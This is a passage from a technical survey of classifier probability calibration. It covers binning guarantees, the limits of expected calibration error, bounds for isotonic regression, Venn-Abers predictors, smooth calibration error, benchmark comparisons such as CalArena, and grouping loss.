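Equal-count binning uses the held-out cases twice, first to place the boundaries and then to estimate the frequencies, and the bound must also account for this. Gupta and colleagues' earlier proof avoided the problem by splitting the held-out set in two, but Gupta and Ramdas showed that the split is unnecessary. Each boundary lies at the score of one held-out case. Given the boundaries, the other cases in a bin behave like independent draws from that bin, so the method only has to leave out the boundary cases, which explains the −1 in the formula. Keeping them, as Zadrozny and Elkan did, adds at most 0.01 to ε in the example.

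With ten bins, the proof with splitting needs about 17,500 held-out cases to bring a new case's probability within 0.1 of the true frequency 90% of the time. The proof without splitting needs 1,500. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, Gupta and Ramdas reached this accuracy with about 1,000 cases when they split and 500 when they did not. Splitting therefore only about doubled the number of cases needed in practice, and the rest of the gap between the proofs came from loose constants in the older one, which used splitting.

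In the same experiments, isotonic regression and equal-width bins did well for a typical new case but poorly when every reported probability had to be accurate. Both methods can base a reported probability on very few cases. Few people receive such a probability, so a large error in it hardly changes the average, but it does affect those people.

All these bounds require independent cases. The pixels of an image are not independent when a program labels each one, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. Neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand separate patients. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, derived a bound for binning that accounts for how strongly one pixel's label affects others. It can still be tight with as few as 50 images, because each image contains so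 many pixels.

### Measuring the error that remains

Someone who uses Platt scaling might measure the ECE on a test set instead of relying on a guarantee. This fails because Platt scaling's map is continuous, so almost every test case has its own reported probability. Measuring the ECE this way works for a map with a few distinct values, because many test cases share each value.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the measured error is far too low. Scores s are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the event occurs exactly when s is between 0.25 and 0.75. Reporting 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated. Reporting 0.495 + 0.01s instead changes each report by at most 0.005, but it raises the ECE from 0 to 0.5, because each score now has its own report and the true frequency at each score is 0 or 1. Measuring the ECE with two bins divided at 0.5 gives only 0.0025, because the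 event occurs in half the cases in each bin.

Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true calibration error but can understate it, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. For every choice of bins and every continuous, injective map from the interval [0, 1] onto itself, there is a distribution on which the measured error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

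They found signs of the same problem in practice. They applied Platt scaling to the top predictions of VGG16, a neural network that classified 64.3% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 15 bins, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. With more bins, it was at least twice as large. (These figures are the square root of the average squared gap, but Kumar and colleagues report similar findings for ECE.)

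Using more bins does not solve the problem, because sampling noise pushes the estimate up. In a bin with 100 test cases and a true frequency of 0.5, the observed frequency differs from 0.5 by 0.04 on average, even when the reported probability is exactly right. For maps with K distinct values, Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected noise from each bin's squared gap. They proved that the number of test cases it needs grows with $\sqrt K$ rather than K.

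No estimator can solve the problem for continuous maps without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that any distribution-free upper limit on the ECE of such a map must usually be at least as large as the average of |y − p|. This is again because each reported probability in the long list of cases has only one outcome. If reports are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, |y − p| averages 1/3. We could not then use a test set of any size to certify an ECE below 1/3 without assumptions about the distribution.

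Kumar and colleagues responded by combining Platt scaling with binning. Their method, scaling-binning, divides the held-out set into three parts.

1. Fit an S-curve, or another small class of maps, to the first part.
2. Use the second part to divide the curve's outputs into K equal-count bins.
3. For each bin, report the average output of the curve among cases from the third part.

In the third step, histogram binning would average the outcomes instead of the curve's outputs. The outputs within a bin are close together, whereas outcomes are 0 or 1, so the average of the outputs has much less noise. The number of cases needed for an error of ε grows roughly as $K+1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $K/\varepsilon^2$ for histogram binning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 bins and an error of 0.05 require 500 cases instead of 40,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the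 calibration error was 35% lower than with histogram binning, using 1,000 held-out cases and 100 bins per class.

But the method keeps the curve's calibration errors. The bound limits its squared calibration error to twice that of the best curve in the class, plus ε². Gupta and Ramdas object that, for some distributions, even the best curve is badly calibrated. In the example of the overlapping uniform distributions, with four equal-count bins, the S-curve's average output between scores of 0 and 1 is 0.67, although the event occurs in half of these cases. With unlimited data, scaling-binning would keep the S-curve's full ECE of 0.118, while histogram binning with the same bins would have an ECE of 0.

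The better choice therefore depends on both the curve and the amount of data. On the credit-card data, scaling-binning was nearly the best method with 1,000 held-out cases, but equal-count histogram binning did better with 7,000.

### A bound for isotonic regression

Isotonic regression produces steps, so the impossibility theorem need not apply to it. But the number of steps is not fixed in advance, and a fit with nearly as many levels as cases would have little support for each one. Rossellini and colleagues showed that this cannot happen when outcomes are 0 or 1. The largest possible number of levels is approximately

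$$\frac{3}{(4\pi^2)^{1/3}}\,n^{2/3}\approx 0.88\,n^{2/3}.$$

For 1,000 cases the formula gives 88, and an exact count gives 89.

Each level is the average outcome in its block, so a block of b cases can only have a level of the form a/b, where a is a whole number. Different levels must be different fractions, so the number of levels is largest when the blocks use the fractions that need the fewest cases. The levels 0 and 1 need one case each, 1/2 needs two, 1/3 and 2/3 need three each, and 1/4 and 3/4 need four each. From number theory, about $3b^2/\pi^2$ such fractions have denominators up to b, and together they need about $2b^3/\pi^2$ cases. Setting the second quantity equal to n and solving for b gives the formula.

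To bound the ECE, Rossellini and colleagues add up the errors of the blocks. A block that covers a share P of all cases contributes P times the gap between its level and its true frequency. For a single interval chosen in advance, this contribution is of order $\sqrt{P/n}$. Isotonic regression chooses its blocks after seeing the outcomes, so the bound has to hold for all intervals at once, which adds a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln n}$. If there are k blocks, their shares add up to 1, so the sum of $\sqrt P$ is at most $\sqrt k$. The ECE is therefore at most of order

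$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln n}{n}},\qquad\text{and with } k\approx 0.88\,n^{2/3}\text{ this is of order } n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln n}.$$

This was the first proof that the ECE of isotonic regression tends to 0 for every distribution. The result holds even if the true frequency falls as the score rises, because the proof uses only the block averages and doesn't assume that the order constraint is correct.

The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. At n = 1,000 and a failure rate of 10%, the explicit version is well above 1, the largest possible ECE, and it does not fall below 1 until n exceeds a billion. Halving $n^{-1/6}$ takes 64 times as many cases. Rossellini and colleagues believe the true rate is better. The fit reaches the maximum number of levels only for a very particular sequence of outcomes, and in their simulations with independent cases the number of levels seemed to grow only as $n^{1/3}$.

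They compare their result with two earlier ones. In 2023, van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and others proved a faster rate of $n^{-1/3}$, at which halving the error takes only eight times as many cases. The proof assumes that c has bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls add up to a finite amount. Most plausible calibration functions satisfy this condition, but no finite sample can confirm that c does.

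In 2025, Allen and others obtained a guarantee that, according to Rossellini and colleagues, essentially bounds the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change that would make the reported probabilities perfectly calibrated. A small distance is a weaker requirement than a low ECE. The reports of 0.495 + 0.01s had an ECE of 0.5, but replacing them all with 0.5 makes them calibrated and changes them by only 0.0025 on average.

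### Venn-Abers prediction

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduces a method with an exact guarantee for any number of held-out cases, but the method reports two probabilities instead of one.

The method fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, first with the case added to the held-out set with outcome 0, and then with outcome 1. The two fits give the new case the values $p_0$ and $p_1$, respectively.

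We can add a new case with a score of 0.37 to the ten held-out cases from the earlier example. If its outcome is 0, it joins the block of three cases just below it, which contains one event, so $p_0=1/4$. If its outcome is 1, it joins the two cases just above it, one of which is an event, so $p_1=2/3$. The wide gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ shows that ten cases provide little information about this score. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the gap narrows quickly as the held-out set grows, but widens when isotonic regression overfits.

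The original version also retrained the classifier for each new case and each possible outcome. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduced faster versions. In the simplest, the classifier stays fixed and only the isotonic fits change.

The guarantee concerns the value that matches the new case's actual outcome, $p_y$, which is $p_0$ if the outcome is 0 and $p_1$ if it is 1:

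$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid p_y\,]=p_y .$$

The proof uses the isotonic fit to all n + 1 cases with their actual outcomes. Among the cases that this fit assigns the level v, a fraction v are events. The cases are independent draws from one distribution, so the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If its level is v, it is therefore an event with probability v.

However, nobody can tell which of the two values is calibrated until the outcome is known. The guarantee is useful only when $p_0$ and $p_1$ are close, because then it hardly matters which one applies. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that each value on its own is calibrated only in large samples.

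Users who need a single number often combine the two values as

$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1},$$

which gives 0.47 in the example. This choice makes the extra log loss, compared with reporting $p_y$, the same whichever outcome occurs. Vovk and Petej intended such formulas only for comparing methods, and they recommend keeping both values because the gap between them carries information about uncertainty.

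The theorem does not prove that the interval from $p_0$ to $p_1$ contains the true probability, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes this as certain. Suppose again that three equally common scores have true frequencies of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. With many held-out cases, both isotonic fits merge the two higher scores, so $p_0$ and $p_1$ are both close to 0.5 for those scores. The interval is narrow and well calibrated, but it contains neither 0.6 nor 0.4.

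## Lower loss and lower calibration error are different aims

The third premise, that lowering the loss and improving calibration are the same aim, can be false whenever the fitted map differs from the true calibration function c(s). Of two such maps, the one with the lower loss can have the higher calibration error.

### How the loss can fall while ECE rises

Suppose a classifier gives four equally common scores, and the event occurs with frequency 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 at those scores. Map A merges the two lower scores into one group and the two upper scores into another, and outputs the frequency of the event in each group. Map B keeps all four scores separate but outputs a probability that is 0.05 too high for each.

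| | Reported probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function c | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.468 |
| Map A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Map B | 0.15, 0.35, 0.75, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.153 | 0.479 |

Moving from A to B lowers both losses but raises the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0 to 0.05. B's calibration error adds 0.0025 to the Brier score, while A's merging adds 0.01 to the refinement error. Which map is better depends on the probability above which the user should act. If that threshold is 0.85, the user would act on the right cases with B and never act with A. If it is 0.33, the user would make no mistakes with A but would wrongly act on the cases with a frequency of 0.3 with B.

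The two measures can also disagree when neither map merges any scores, because the Brier score squares each gap and ECE does not. A map that is wrong by 0.2 for one case in ten, and right for the rest, has an ECE of 0.02 and a squared calibration error of 0.004. A map that is wrong by 0.04 for every case has twice the ECE, but its squared calibration error is 0.0016. The second map therefore has the lower Brier score despite its higher ECE.

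Results on real data confirm that ranking classifiers by ECE alone favours those that discard information. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* ranked 21 classifiers, including a dummy that always reports the base rate, on 30 datasets. The dummy had the best average rank, 3.16, on an index derived from ECE.

### Smooth calibration error

Another fault of ECE is that a tiny change in the reports can cause a large change in its value. In an earlier example, reporting 0.495 + 0.01s instead of a constant 0.5 raised ECE from 0 to 0.5. Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, does not jump in this way.

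Calibrated probabilities make $\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,h(p)]$ zero for every bounded function h, so we can measure error by looking for the function h that makes this expectation as large as possible. If h can be any function with values between −1 and 1, the best choice is 1 wherever the reports are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. The expectation is then the average absolute gap, which is ECE. Smooth calibration error allows only functions that change slowly:

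$$\mathrm{smCE}=\sup_{h}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)\,h(p)\bigr],\qquad |h(p)-h(p')|\le|p-p'|,\quad |h|\le1 .$$

In the example, all the reports lie between 0.495 and 0.505, so h can vary by at most 0.01 across them. Errors at neighbouring reports therefore almost cancel, and the smooth calibration error is about 0.0006. Systematic errors do not cancel in this way. Map B overstates every probability by 0.05, so choosing h = −1 everywhere gives it a smooth calibration error of 0.05, the same as its ECE.

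### The post-processing gap

Błasiok and colleagues' exact test for calibration asks whether any relabelling of the reports lowers a strictly proper loss. Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version for probabilities that are only roughly calibrated. They define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in expected squared loss that a relabelling k can achieve, provided that the adjustment k(p) − p changes no faster than p itself:

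$$\mathrm{gap}=\mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2]-\inf_k\,\mathbb{E}[(y-k(p))^2].$$

Their theorem is that each quantity bounds the other:

$$\mathrm{smCE}^2\ \le\ \mathrm{gap}\ \le\ 2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

Write the relabelling as p + h(p). Expanding the square shows that it lowers the loss by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,h(p)]-\mathbb{E}[h(p)^2].$$

The first term is at most 2 smCE and the second can only reduce the total, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, let $\beta = \mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,h(p)]$ for a function h. If we move each report by βh(p) instead of h(p), the loss falls by $2\beta^2-\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(p)^2]$, which is at least β² because |h| ≤ 1. Clipping the results to [0, 1] cannot raise the loss. Since we can choose h so that β is as close to smCE as we like, the gap is at least smCE².

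If the best allowed adjustment to the predicted probabilities lowers the Brier score by no more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar theorem holds for log loss, but the adjustments must apply to the log-odds. If they applied to the probabilities, the largest possible reduction in loss could be arbitrarily larger than the smooth calibration error.

A calibrator with a narrow function class can minimise its loss without meeting the theorem's condition. Platt scaling stops when no other slope or intercept lowers the log loss, but the theorem requires that no slowly changing relabelling lowers the loss, and most such relabellings produce a curve that is not an S-curve. For the two overlapping uniform distributions, the fitted S-curve has a smooth calibration error of about 0.012, and such a relabelling would lower its Brier score by about 0.013. Fitting on more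 held-out data would not find this improvement, because the procedure searches only S-curves.

Minimising a loss does bound the calibration error when the class contains the relabelled versions of its members. Błasiok and colleagues consider a method that minimises the squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity, where relabelling the output adds at most 1 to the complexity. At the minimum, no relabelling can lower the squared loss by more than λ, because the relabelled predictor would then have a smaller sum. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most $\sqrt\lambda$.

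Deep neural networks may nearly meet this condition, because a few extra layers can do a simple relabelling. Błasiok and colleagues suggest, informally, that this is why many recent networks are well calibrated without correction. Earlier image classifiers were often badly calibrated, and they fitted small datasets so closely that a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new images.

### Small smooth error, bad decisions

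A low smooth calibration error doesn't protect everyone who acts on the probabilities. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an event always occurs in one of two equally common kinds of case and never in the other. A predictor reports 0.49 when the event will occur and 0.51 when it won't.

The smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, because the two reported probabilities, 0.49 and 0.51, are so close together. But a user who acts whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 makes the wrong decision every time, since the event always happens when the report is 0.49 and never when it is 0.51. Swapping the two reports would make every decision right. The theorem about the post-processing gap does not rule this out, because it covers only slowly changing adjustments and the squared loss, which is nearly the same for 0.49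 and 0.51. The problem does show up in the ECE, which is 0.51.

Gopalan and colleagues repair the guarantee by adding random noise to each report, drawn evenly from −σ to σ. They prove that for every proper loss with values between −1 and 1, no relabelling of the noisy reports can then lower the expected loss by more than a constant times

$$\sigma+\frac{\mathrm{smCE}}{\sigma}.$$

Setting σ to the square root of the smooth calibration error makes both terms equally small. In the example, noise much larger than 0.01 makes the two kinds of case almost indistinguishable. The user is then right about half the time, and no relabelling of the noisy reports does much better. Someone with the original reports could swap them and always be right, so the noise achieves its guarantee by destroying information. Adding the noise has the same effect as rounding each report to a grid with a randomly chosen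 starting point, which is a form of binning.

Choosing between ECE and smooth calibration error involves a trade-off. According to Gopalan and colleagues, ECE limits how much any relabelling could reduce a bounded proper loss, which makes it relevant to decisions, but it is hard to estimate from predictions and outcomes alone. Smooth calibration error is easy to estimate, and they give a new proof that it is within a factor of two of the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated distribution of predictions and outcomes.

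### Should a calibrator minimise something else?

In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that proper losses are the wrong objective for a calibrator. A proper loss is minimised by the true probability only on average over many outcomes for the same score, but a held-out set usually has just one outcome, 0 or 1, per score. They conclude that minimising the loss tends to overfit these single outcomes, which makes the probabilities overconfident and leaves the calibration error uncontrolled.

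They propose a stricter goal. Probabilities are h-calibrated if every reported probability is within h of the true probability for that case, given the features available to the calibrator. Since nobody can observe the true probability of a single case, their method works with groups. It sorts the reported probabilities, slides a window over M consecutive ones, and compares the average report in each window W with the frequency of the event. In simplified form, the penalty for one window is

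$$\max\Bigl(\Bigl|\frac1M\sum_{i\in W}(y_i-p_i)\Bigr|-\epsilon,\ 0\Bigr),$$

so gaps smaller than a tolerance ε cost nothing. The method minimises a weighted average of these penalties over a family of increasing maps, which preserve the classifier's ranking of the classes for each case. With M = 1, ε = 0, equal weights and squared gaps, the objective becomes the Brier score.

A calibrator can overfit single outcomes, as Huang and colleagues say, but the risk depends mainly on the function class. For any fixed map, the average loss over single outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. Overfitting becomes a problem when a method can choose among so many maps that some match the outcomes by luck, which is much less likely with an S-curve because it has only two parameters. Using windows does not remove the risk, since their frequencies are computed from the same single outcomes.

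Most of the studies they cite as evidence against proper losses changed how a whole network was trained. A network with millions of parameters can overfit in ways that a two-parameter calibrator fitted to held-out data cannot.

Their theory also guarantees less than the goal of h-calibration suggests. They concede that no method can guarantee an error below h for every case when each case has only one outcome and nothing is assumed about the probabilities. They prove instead that, with high probability, their probabilities are at most α further from the true ones than those from a proper loss. The chance of failure is at most $2/(\alpha\sqrt M)$, where M is the number of probabilities in each window. To limit that chance to 10% with a margin α of 0.1, each window would need 40,000 probabilities. The proof also measures distance by averaging errors over windows, as the method's objective does,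 so errors in opposite directions within a window can cancel.

Huang and colleagues report that their method had the lowest average calibration error, across several measures, of the calibrators they tested on standard benchmarks. This is evidence that the windowed objective works well in practice, but it does not show that proper losses have the wrong target. Among strictly increasing maps for a two-class problem, the refinement error is fixed, so minimising either objective moves the map towards c. The two objectives differ in how they weight errors and average out noise.

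### Ranking calibrators by how much they lower the loss

In the CalArena benchmark, Berta and colleagues judge calibrators by the opposite standard. Their measure is post-hoc improvement, the average loss on test cases before applying the map minus the average loss afterwards:

$$\Phi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,s_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(y_i,g(s_i)\bigr).$$

No map of the score can reduce the refinement error, so if the test loss falls after recalibration, calibration has improved, unless the drop is due to sampling noise in the test set. This check doesn't require an estimate of the calibration error itself.

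The argument is sound for a single calibrator, but the calibrator with the larger improvement is not necessarily better calibrated. Map B would beat map A on this measure even though A is perfectly calibrated. Berta and colleagues accept this because they want to penalise calibrators that discard information. When all the maps are injective, the measure ranks them by calibration error, as defined by the chosen loss. When some merge scores, it ranks them by calibration error and lost refinement combined.

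The choice of loss matters as well. Berta and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure because log loss can be infinite.

CalArena contains 1,791 experiments, each of which pairs a dataset with a trained classifier. Of these, 1,159 have two classes:

- 832 use classical models for tables of data, such as random forests and boosted trees
- 314 use recent neural networks for tables of data
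- 13 use image classifiers, on only three datasets

Berta and colleagues fitted 19 calibrators in each two-class experiment and included the uncalibrated scores as a twentieth competitor. A method's win rate is the share of the other competitors that it beats on the Brier score, averaged over experiments.

Quadratic scaling had the highest win rate averaged over the three groups, followed by Platt scaling on log-odds and by beta calibration. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to the log-odds before applying the S-curve, to allow for classes whose scores have unequal variances.

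The table gives the average improvement in the Brier score, multiplied by 100, and each method's rank on ECE with 15 bins.

| Method | Classical tabular | Recent tabular | Images | ECE rank, classical | ECE rank, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 13 | 7 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 12 | 8 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 17 | 11 |
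| Centred isotonic regression | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.60 | 10 | 10 |
| Venn-Abers (single value) | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 | 7 | 6 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 | 5 | 5 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 19 | 19 |
| Histogram, equal-width bins | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 4 | 4 |
| No calibration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Histogram, equal-count bins | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 | 1 | 3 |

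The two aims diverge most clearly for histogram binning with equal-count bins. On the classical tabular models, it reduced ECE more than any other method but did worst on the Brier score, because its ten bins lost more refinement than they gained in calibration. All 19 calibrators lowered ECE on average in all three groups, including those that raised the Brier score, so a user judging by average ECE alone would have had no reason to reject any of them.

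The gains on tabular data are small. For the classical models, the best win rate was about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for leaving the scores alone. The 95% intervals around the tabular averages are roughly ±0.4 to ±0.5 in the table's units, and all of them include zero. By win rate, the binning methods and Platt scaling on probabilities did worse than no calibration on the classical models, although some of them improved the Brier score on average. This can happen when a method loses most comparisons by a little but wins a few by a lot. For the image classifiers, Platt scaling on log-odds had a win rate above 0.8, while the uncalibrated scores had a win rate below 0.2.

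These results also support two points from earlier sections. Platt scaling did better on log-odds than on probabilities in all three groups. Centred isotonic regression, which replaces the steps with sloping lines, improved on ordinary isotonic regression for both kinds of tabular model. Ordinary isotonic regression had a larger average gain for images, but with only 13 experiments the difference could easily be due to chance.

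The methods rank differently under log loss. Isotonic regression raised the log loss by 0.16 on the classical tabular models, because it can report probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. The single-value version of Venn-Abers prediction lowered it by 0.016, although it also relies on isotonic fits. Its formula can't produce 0 or 1, because it uses two fits that include the new case, one with a positive outcome and the other with a negative outcome.

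### An extreme case with a thousand classes

CalArena also includes eight classifiers that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For these, the researchers fitted a separate histogram for each class and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With equal-count bins, ECE for the most probable class improved by 0.028, but accuracy fell by 74 percentage points.

If each class accounts for one photograph in a thousand, it can make up at most about 1% of a bin that holds a tenth of all photographs. The average photograph falls in the top bin of 100 classes, so the histograms can't separate the correct class from dozens of others. Confidence and accuracy both fall sharply, but they still roughly match, so ECE is low. The multiclass Brier score, which sums the squared error over all classes, worsened by 0.65.

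With several classes, even smooth maps can make the probabilities worse if they have too many parameters. Matrix scaling multiplies the log-probabilities of K classes by a full K × K matrix and adds K intercepts. On 20 other image experiments, it worsened the Brier score by 0.10. Structured matrix scaling uses the same maps but penalises large coefficients, with a strength that depends on the number of cases and classes. It improved the Brier score by 0.05, the best result of any method. A large function class can therefore work if the fitting procedure penalises its more complicated members.

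CalArena runs every method with fixed settings. Histogram binning, for example, always starts with ten bins, whatever the size of the held-out set, so with a well-chosen number of bins it might do better than it does in the table.

### A second benchmark, and the cost of holding data back

*Classifier Calibration at Scale*, by Manokhin and Grønhaug, addresses a similar question with fewer calibrators, on 30 two-class datasets from the collection that supplied CalArena's recent tabular models. It tested Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration, Venn-Abers prediction and Pearsonify, a software package that puts intervals around predicted probabilities. Pearsonify made both losses worse on average.

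| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of cases improved | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.1% | 54.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% | 57.5% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | Small fall | Not given |
| Isotonic regression | Slight rise | Not given | −3.7% | 52.5% |

In both benchmarks, beta calibration is a good choice and isotonic regression does better on the Brier score than on log loss. The results for Platt scaling differ. It improved log loss in only half of the cases in Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark, but was among the leaders in CalArena when applied to log-odds. The input may explain the difference. Manokhin and Grønhaug describe fitting an S-curve to the classifier's raw score, but they refer to scikit-learn, whose sigmoid option did poorly in CalArena when given probabilities.

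The averages also combine very different results for different classifiers. Calibration generally lowered the log loss of linear discriminant analysis, a simple classical method, and raised that of CatBoost, a strong program for boosted decision trees. Without calibration, CatBoost and two other strong models, TabICL and the Explainable Boosting Machine, ranked ahead of all their calibrated versions.

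Part of this harm may come from having less training data rather than from the calibration maps. Manokhin and Grønhaug trained the uncalibrated classifiers on all the available training cases, but held some back whenever they fitted a calibrator. CalArena applies each map to a classifier that is already fixed, so it measures only the map's effect. Its comparison is therefore more relevant to readers who already have a trained classifier and spare labelled cases. Manokhin and Grønhaug's study is more relevant to those still deciding how to divide their data, because a strong classifier may gain more from the extra training cases than from calibration.

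*Predicting good probabilities with supervised learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression on small held-out sets, and that isotonic regression did at least as well once there were about 1,000 cases. Later writers often repeat this number as a minimum for isotonic regression, but it came from a particular set of classifiers and datasets, and from a comparison with Platt scaling alone. CalArena's averages pool held-out sets of different sizes, so they do not test the threshold, but they show that smooth maps with two or three parameters are still hard to outperform.

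## What no function of the score can repair

Platt scaling, linear calibration, histogram binning and isotonic regression all compute the reported probability from the score alone, so two cases with the same score always get the same probability, whatever else the user knows about them. The fourth premise, that the score carries all the information the probability should reflect, is false when the event is more likely in one of those cases than in the other.

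Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.7 to two equally large groups of patients. In one group 90% have the disease, and in the other 50%. The true calibration function averages the two, so c(0.7) = 0.7, and a perfect calibrator reports 0.7 for everyone. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but for every patient the reported probability differs from the rate in their group by 0.2. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second would give (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The difference, 0.04, is the 0.2 error squared. A larger held-out set would not reduce this error, because it would only give a more precise estimate of c(0.7), which is already 0.7.

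### Grouping loss

Write x for all the recorded features of a case, $q=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ for the frequency of the event among cases with those features, and r for its frequency among cases with the reported probability p. The Brier score then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-r)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(r-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}} .$$

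The last two terms add up to the refinement error. The grouping loss is the variance of the true frequencies among cases with the same report, which is 0.04 in the example. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive the same split for every proper loss and interpret the grouping loss as the information lost when a classifier compresses the features into a score. For log loss, the grouping loss in the example is 0.10, because the loss is 0.61 when every patient gets a report of 0.7 and 0.51 when each of the two groups gets its own report.

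No function of the score can lower the refinement error, so calibration can reduce only the first term. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate this with simulated data in which they knew q. Recalibrating a score based on one of two features brought the calibration error close to zero but hardly changed the grouping loss. A score based on both features had much less grouping loss. Rounding a score to a few values increased the grouping loss.

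The boundary between grouping loss and irreducible loss depends on the recorded features. If the hospital never records each patient's group, no model of its data can separate the groups, and the 0.04 is part of the irreducible loss.

Combining classifiers can recover lost information, but the combined score needs its own calibration map. In another of Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's examples, two calibrated scores are each either 0.25 or 0.75, and all four pairs are equally common. The event never occurs when both scores are 0.25, always occurs when both are 0.75, and occurs half the time when they disagree. Either score alone has a Brier score of 0.188. Averaging them lowers the Brier score to 0.156, but the average is miscalibrated, because it is 0.25 when the event never occurs and 0.75 when it always does. Mapping averages of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to 0, 0.5 and 1 lowers the Brier score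 further, to 0.125.

### Estimating what the score hides

Nobody can observe q for a single case, so we can't calculate the grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, showed how to estimate a lower bound. They use a decision tree to divide the cases in one score bin into regions with similar features, then measure how much the frequency of the event varies between regions. This gives a lower bound because it misses variation within regions. If a tree separated the two groups of patients perfectly, the estimate would be the full 0.04. If three-quarters of the patients in one region came from the first group, and three-quarters of those in the other region came from the second, the regions would have frequencies of 0.8 and 0.6, and the estimate would be only 0.01.

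The method makes two corrections. It subtracts the variance expected from sampling, because frequencies in small regions vary by chance. It also subtracts an estimate of the grouping loss that binning adds by combining cases with slightly different scores. To avoid overfitting, it fits the tree's regions on one half of the data and computes the frequencies on the other half.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that classify images, using ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. The event to predict was that the network's most probable class was correct. They also tested BART, a language model, on questions about five topics from its training and five new ones. The table shows their estimates before and after isotonic regression, in units of squared loss.

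| Model and data | Calibration error, before | After | Grouping loss (lower bound), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT L-16, ImageNet-R | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| BART, familiar topics | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

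Isotonic regression removed nearly all the calibration error but almost none of the grouping loss. The calibrator was fitted to the same kind of data as the test cases, so unsuitable held-out data can't explain the remaining loss. On familiar data, the estimates of grouping loss were close to zero, but they are lower bounds, so the true loss could be higher.

### What grouping loss costs a decision

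Grouping loss matters to a user when it puts some cases on the wrong side of the threshold for acting. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, bounded this cost. Let t be the threshold, r a calibrated probability and G the grouping loss among cases given r. The regret is the expected extra cost compared with knowing q, as a share of the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss. It satisfies

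$$\max(G-V,\,0)\ \le\ \text{regret}\ \le\ \tfrac12\Bigl(\sqrt{G+(r-t)^2}-|r-t|\Bigr),$$

where V is (1 − r)(r − t) if r is at least t, and r(t − r) otherwise. For the two groups of patients, r = 0.7 and G = 0.04.

| Threshold t | Lower bound | Actual regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.062 |

With a threshold of 0.3, a doctor should treat both groups, and a reported probability of 0.7 leads to the right decision for everyone. With a threshold of 0.8, the doctor should treat only the first group, but treats nobody because 0.7 is below the threshold. Grouping loss does the most harm when the calibrated probability is close to the threshold.

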